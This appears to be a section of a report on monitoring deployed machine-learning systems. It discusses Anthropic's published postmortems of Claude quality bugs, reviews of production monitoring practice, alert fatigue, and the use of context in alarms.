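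*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a simulation study with retinal images, recommends testing a monitor on past shifts in a deployed system before using it live. This would show whether the monitor detects real changes and how quickly. But records of past shifts can include only those that somebody noticed, so the test may reveal little about faults that everyone missed.

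## Incident reports and surveys of practice

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has published two accounts of faults that its quality measures missed. Claude writes text and code instead of predicting a duration or a risk, so it is only partly comparable to the surgery model. The accounts are still useful because they describe how each fault arose, which requests it affected and how the company found it.

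### Three bugs in August 2025

Anthropic runs its models on servers with three kinds of chip, and routing software decides which server handles a request. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, McAllister (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs in the software around the models.

The first bug began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts on 5 August. It affected about 0.8 per cent of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers made it more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

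The second bug was a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each candidate for the next token a probability. From 25 August, the wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.

The third bug came at about the same time, with an update to the software that chooses each token. To save time, this software used an approximate method to find the most probable candidates. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens highest, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. An older workaround had hidden the problem until Anthropic, believing it had fixed the cause, removed the workaround.

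The share of requests understates how many people the first bug affected. About 30 per cent of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software with Claude, had at least one message go to the wrong server. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the harm was concentrated in particular conversations. An average over requests doesn't show whether a hundred bad answers went to a hundred users or to one.

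Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests and performance metrics did not reveal the problem. "The evaluations we ran simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting," the company wrote (quoted in Willison, 2025). One reason it gave is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final answer may record a success even if the user saw mistakes along the way.

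Some of the delay is due to dilution, because normal answers mask the effect of misrouted ones on the average. Suppose a misrouted answer scores half a standard deviation worse than a normal one. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong server, it takes about 240,000 scored answers for the expected drop in the average to reach 1.96 standard errors. At 16 per cent, it takes about 600. So by the end of August, even a simple average over a modest random sample of live answers might have revealed the fault. McAllister's list of remedies includes running quality tests continuously on the live systems to catch errors like the misrouting. The main weakness by then was therefore probably that the tests did not follow the same route as users' requests.

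Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with recent changes to its systems, including that day's traffic change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log of the incident, detailed user reports helped the company identify and isolate the bugs. The company corrected the routing on 4 September, a month after the error began.

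### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes another three causes of complaints:

1. On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning that Claude does before answering, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April.
2. On 26 March it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the deletion happen again at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made its earlier choices and repeated itself. The company fixed this on 10 April.
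3. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. This made Claude's code worse, and the company removed it on 20 April.

The first change was a deliberate trade-off. In Anthropic's tests, it slightly lowered performance and greatly shortened waits on most tasks. The company judged this acceptable, but many users disagreed. The tests may have been accurate, but they did not show how much quality users would give up for speed.

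The second was an ordinary programming error. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It does not give the share of sessions affected.

The third passed several weeks of internal testing without any decline in the chosen evaluations. When the company later removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3 per cent drop. The problem was coverage, because splitting the original scores into groups would not have revealed the drop if none of the tests contained the kind of task that suffered.

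The instruction also went out on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. If the new model was better at most tasks, its improvement could have offset the harm from the instruction in any comparison of average coding quality before and after that day. To isolate the harm, an engineer would have had to compare the same model with and without the instruction, as Anthropic eventually did.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. Users again supplied the decisive evidence, through the program's feedback command and examples they posted online.

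### Which monitors could have found these faults

Nobody could have applied loss attribution to Claude as Lundberg and colleagues applied it to the surgery model, because a prompt has no fixed list of named features and most answers have no recorded outcome. The nearest substitutes for features are facts about a request, such as the type of server, the kind of chip and the time since the previous message. If a person or another model scores a sample of answers for quality, engineers can group the answers by these facts and compute an average score for each group.

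They could also send the same prompts to two types of server and compare the scores. This would show the server's effect directly, so they wouldn't need Shapley values to divide the loss.

Anthropic adopted a few of the simpler checks in this table after users had complained. The other entries are inferences from how the faults worked:

| Fault | Input drift detection | Quality score by group | Simpler check |
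|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | No, users' prompts had not changed | Yes, by type of server | Count requests that reach the wrong type of server |
| Stray characters | No, for the same reason | Yes, by type of chip | Count unexpected characters in answers |
| Dropped tokens | No, for the same reason | Perhaps, by type of chip, but many answers were normal | Compare the approximate method with an exact one |
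| Deleted reasoning | Yes, if it measures how much earlier reasoning the model receives | Yes, by whether the session had been idle | Count requests that cannot reuse stored text |
| Limit on length | Yes, but only as a change the company already knew about | Only if the tests include the affected tasks | Test each new instruction separately |

The deleted reasoning most resembles the blank anesthesia field in the hospital data, because in both cases software removed information before the model could use it. The bug also prevented Claude Code from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes made users reach their usage limits faster. Charting how often this reuse failed would not have required judging the quality of any answer.

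Counting stray characters works for the 2025 incident because the software that produced the answers had changed, so its outputs could change even though the prompts had not. The surgery model, by contrast, was a fixed rule, so an equal swap of operating room names left the distribution of its predictions unchanged. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to the tests it runs before releasing new software.

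InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn, a software developer, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check one small part of a program. A unit test for the dropped tokens could have compared the approximate method with an exact one on fixed inputs. The test might still have passed, because the bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

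### Why published incidents are a biased sample

Published incident reports cover only the faults that someone noticed and the company chose to disclose. Suppose a company has 100 faults in a year. Its overall measures catch 60 within an hour, and engineers repair them without a public report. Users notice another ten, which the company describes in detailed public reports. Nobody notices the remaining 30. Every published incident is then one that the overall measures missed, although those measures caught most of the faults.

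The two accounts therefore show that important faults can escape a company's overall measures, but not how often this happens. They also make users seem better at detecting faults than they usually are, because people who write software with Claude see its answers and can often tell when one is wrong. If a model predicts that a 180-minute operation will take 60 minutes, the patient never sees the prediction, and hospital staff may attribute the delay to the operation itself.

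The causes given in published reports also depend on what engineers could reconstruct. Anthropic rolled back the change behind its third bug of 2025 for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had not been able to reproduce the bug there. Because companies report on their own mistakes, outsiders usually cannot check their accounts of which measures looked normal. The advertising faults at Meta described earlier are selected in the opposite way, because engineers there start from a change in overall performance and so are most likely to investigate faults large enough to move it.

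### How often anyone tests a monitor in live use

Reviews of the literature draw on many more organisations than a few incident reports can. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, collected 94 sources, of which 37 were academic publications and 57 came from elsewhere, mostly vendors' websites and preprints. Sixteen of the 94 report on practitioners' experience. The other 78 present a method or tool, with the following evidence that it works:

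| Evidence | Academic publications | Other sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline or controlled tests | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |

The 78 sources contain nine live evaluations, most of them in academic publications. A third of the academic publications that present a method tested it in live use, compared with one of the 54 other sources. Few vendors' websites contain an experiment, as might be expected of sites that exist to sell products. Vendors often report adoption instead, which doesn't show whether their alarms were right. One company says that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and another says that it has monitored more than 10 billion predictions.

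The academic figure is less encouraging than it looks, because the review excluded methods that practitioners had neither developed nor used, such as monitors that researchers had tested only on benchmarks or in simulations. Live tests should therefore be more common among the remaining methods than in monitoring research as a whole. An earlier review by most of the same team, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, did not restrict itself to production, and 100 of its 136 sources were formal publications. The smaller academic share in 2026 is probably due in part to the stricter criteria.

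Even a live evaluation may not measure what an operator needs to know, including whether a detector leads to useful repairs. Naveed and colleagues found that most evaluations reported technical results such as accuracy, drift measures or speed, and few examined the effect on the monitor's users or on the business.

The evidence is weakest for generative AI, the category that includes Claude. Of the 50 sources on it, 46 are not academic publications, and 33 are vendors' websites. Many of the vendors' tools use a second language model to score the first one's answers. These scores could replace missing outcomes in a chart of average quality, but their value depends on how well the second model agrees with users and experts. Researchers have rarely tested this agreement in live systems.

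### What teams monitor

The sources in the review most often monitor operational performance (such as speed and cost), changes in features, safety, and changes in predictions. Only two monitor concept change itself, though many monitor predictive performance, which usually falls when the concept changes. But teams without outcomes depend on indirect measures, and Naveed and colleagues conclude that existing methods are better at finding visible changes than at showing whether those changes do harm.

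The review has a category for prediction attribution, meaning changes in how much each feature contributes to the predictions, but none for dividing the loss among features. It therefore cannot show how many teams use the method that Lundberg and colleagues proposed. Prediction attribution is much less common than tests of features or predictions.

Checks of separate groups are also uncommon. Software most often detects problems by comparing a number with a threshold, measuring the distance between distributions or applying fixed rules. Few sources describe software that checks particular groups for faults, and most of those sources are academic. This gap is serious because the faults at Anthropic and the swapped operating rooms each affected only some of the cases.

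No source covers the whole system, from data preparation through the model and its servers to the effect on users. Finding the cause of a fault across these parts is the most frequently reported difficulty, in 31 of the 94 sources, and only a few offer direct help with it. By contrast, nine sources report difficulty telling real drift from normal variation, and 18 offer some remedy. Research and products may therefore have concentrated on the easier problem.

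These counts are a rough guide to what troubles engineers, because only a third of the reported difficulties come from studies of practitioners. The others come from people presenting a method or selling a tool, who have a reason to mention the problem it addresses.

### Alarms that people stop reading

The review includes eight interview studies of practitioners, with 126 participants in total, and seven surveys, with 720. A recurring complaint is alert fatigue, in which engineers receive so many false or unimportant alarms that they stop paying attention. Naveed and colleagues attribute it to unsuitable measures and badly chosen thresholds. Leest and colleagues, who also draw on interviews and case studies, report that tests comparing two samples of data raise too many alarms when nobody has specified what normal variation looks like.

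Suppose a team tests 200 features every day, and each test has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. The team can expect about 60 false alarms in a 30-day month. If one real fault also occurs and the monitor detects it, only one alarm in 61 is real. Engineers who learn this may investigate just one alarm in five. They would then find only 18 per cent of faults with a monitor that detects 90 per cent, assuming real alarms look no different from false ones and each fault raises a single alarm.

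One broken pipeline can set off alarms for many features at once. That makes the fault harder to overlook, but engineers must work out that dozens of alarms have a single cause. Naveed and colleagues list grouping such alarms as an unsolved problem. They also warn that adding monitors or making them more sensitive often creates more work without improving the response.

Interviews are a good way to learn about this burden because they can reveal that somebody stopped reading the alarms, which a log does not record. But they don't measure it reliably. People remember striking failures better than ordinary weeks, and they may describe what their team is supposed to do instead of what it does. Those who agree to an interview about monitoring are probably also more interested in it than most. The studies show that false alarms annoy and distract engineers, but not what share of alarms were false.

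### Adding context to an alarm

Leest and colleagues argue that many unhelpful alarms result from a lack of context, meaning any information beyond a model's features, predictions and outcomes. They found that organisations already use such information, but often in an improvised way. An engineer might set an alarm to go off if the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10 per cent, and record the reason only in a chat message or a private note. When that engineer leaves, the alarm may remain without anyone knowing why it exists.

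They classify context by three questions:

- Does it concern the outside world or the technical system?
- Does it describe what is happening, how things are connected or how they ought to be?
- Does it exist in a form that software can use, or only in informal notes and people's memories?

The information missing in Anthropic's first incident was that a change had been made on 29 August. In this scheme, that is information about the technical system that describes what was happening. A chart of complaints that automatically marked all such changes would have shown this one on the same day as the rise in complaints. That would have given engineers a short list of changes to check, though it would not have proved a connection, particularly if the company makes many changes every day.

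Leest and colleagues reviewed 94 studies, a different set from that of Naveed and colleagues, and included only work that explicitly uses context. Their review can therefore show how people use contextual information, but not how common each use is or whether monitors with context outperform those without it.

To get better evidence, Naveed and colleagues recommend checking a sample of cases that raised no alarm and planting faults in different parts of a system. For each planted fault, they would record whether the monitor detects it, how long engineers take to find the cause, and how much manual work that requires.
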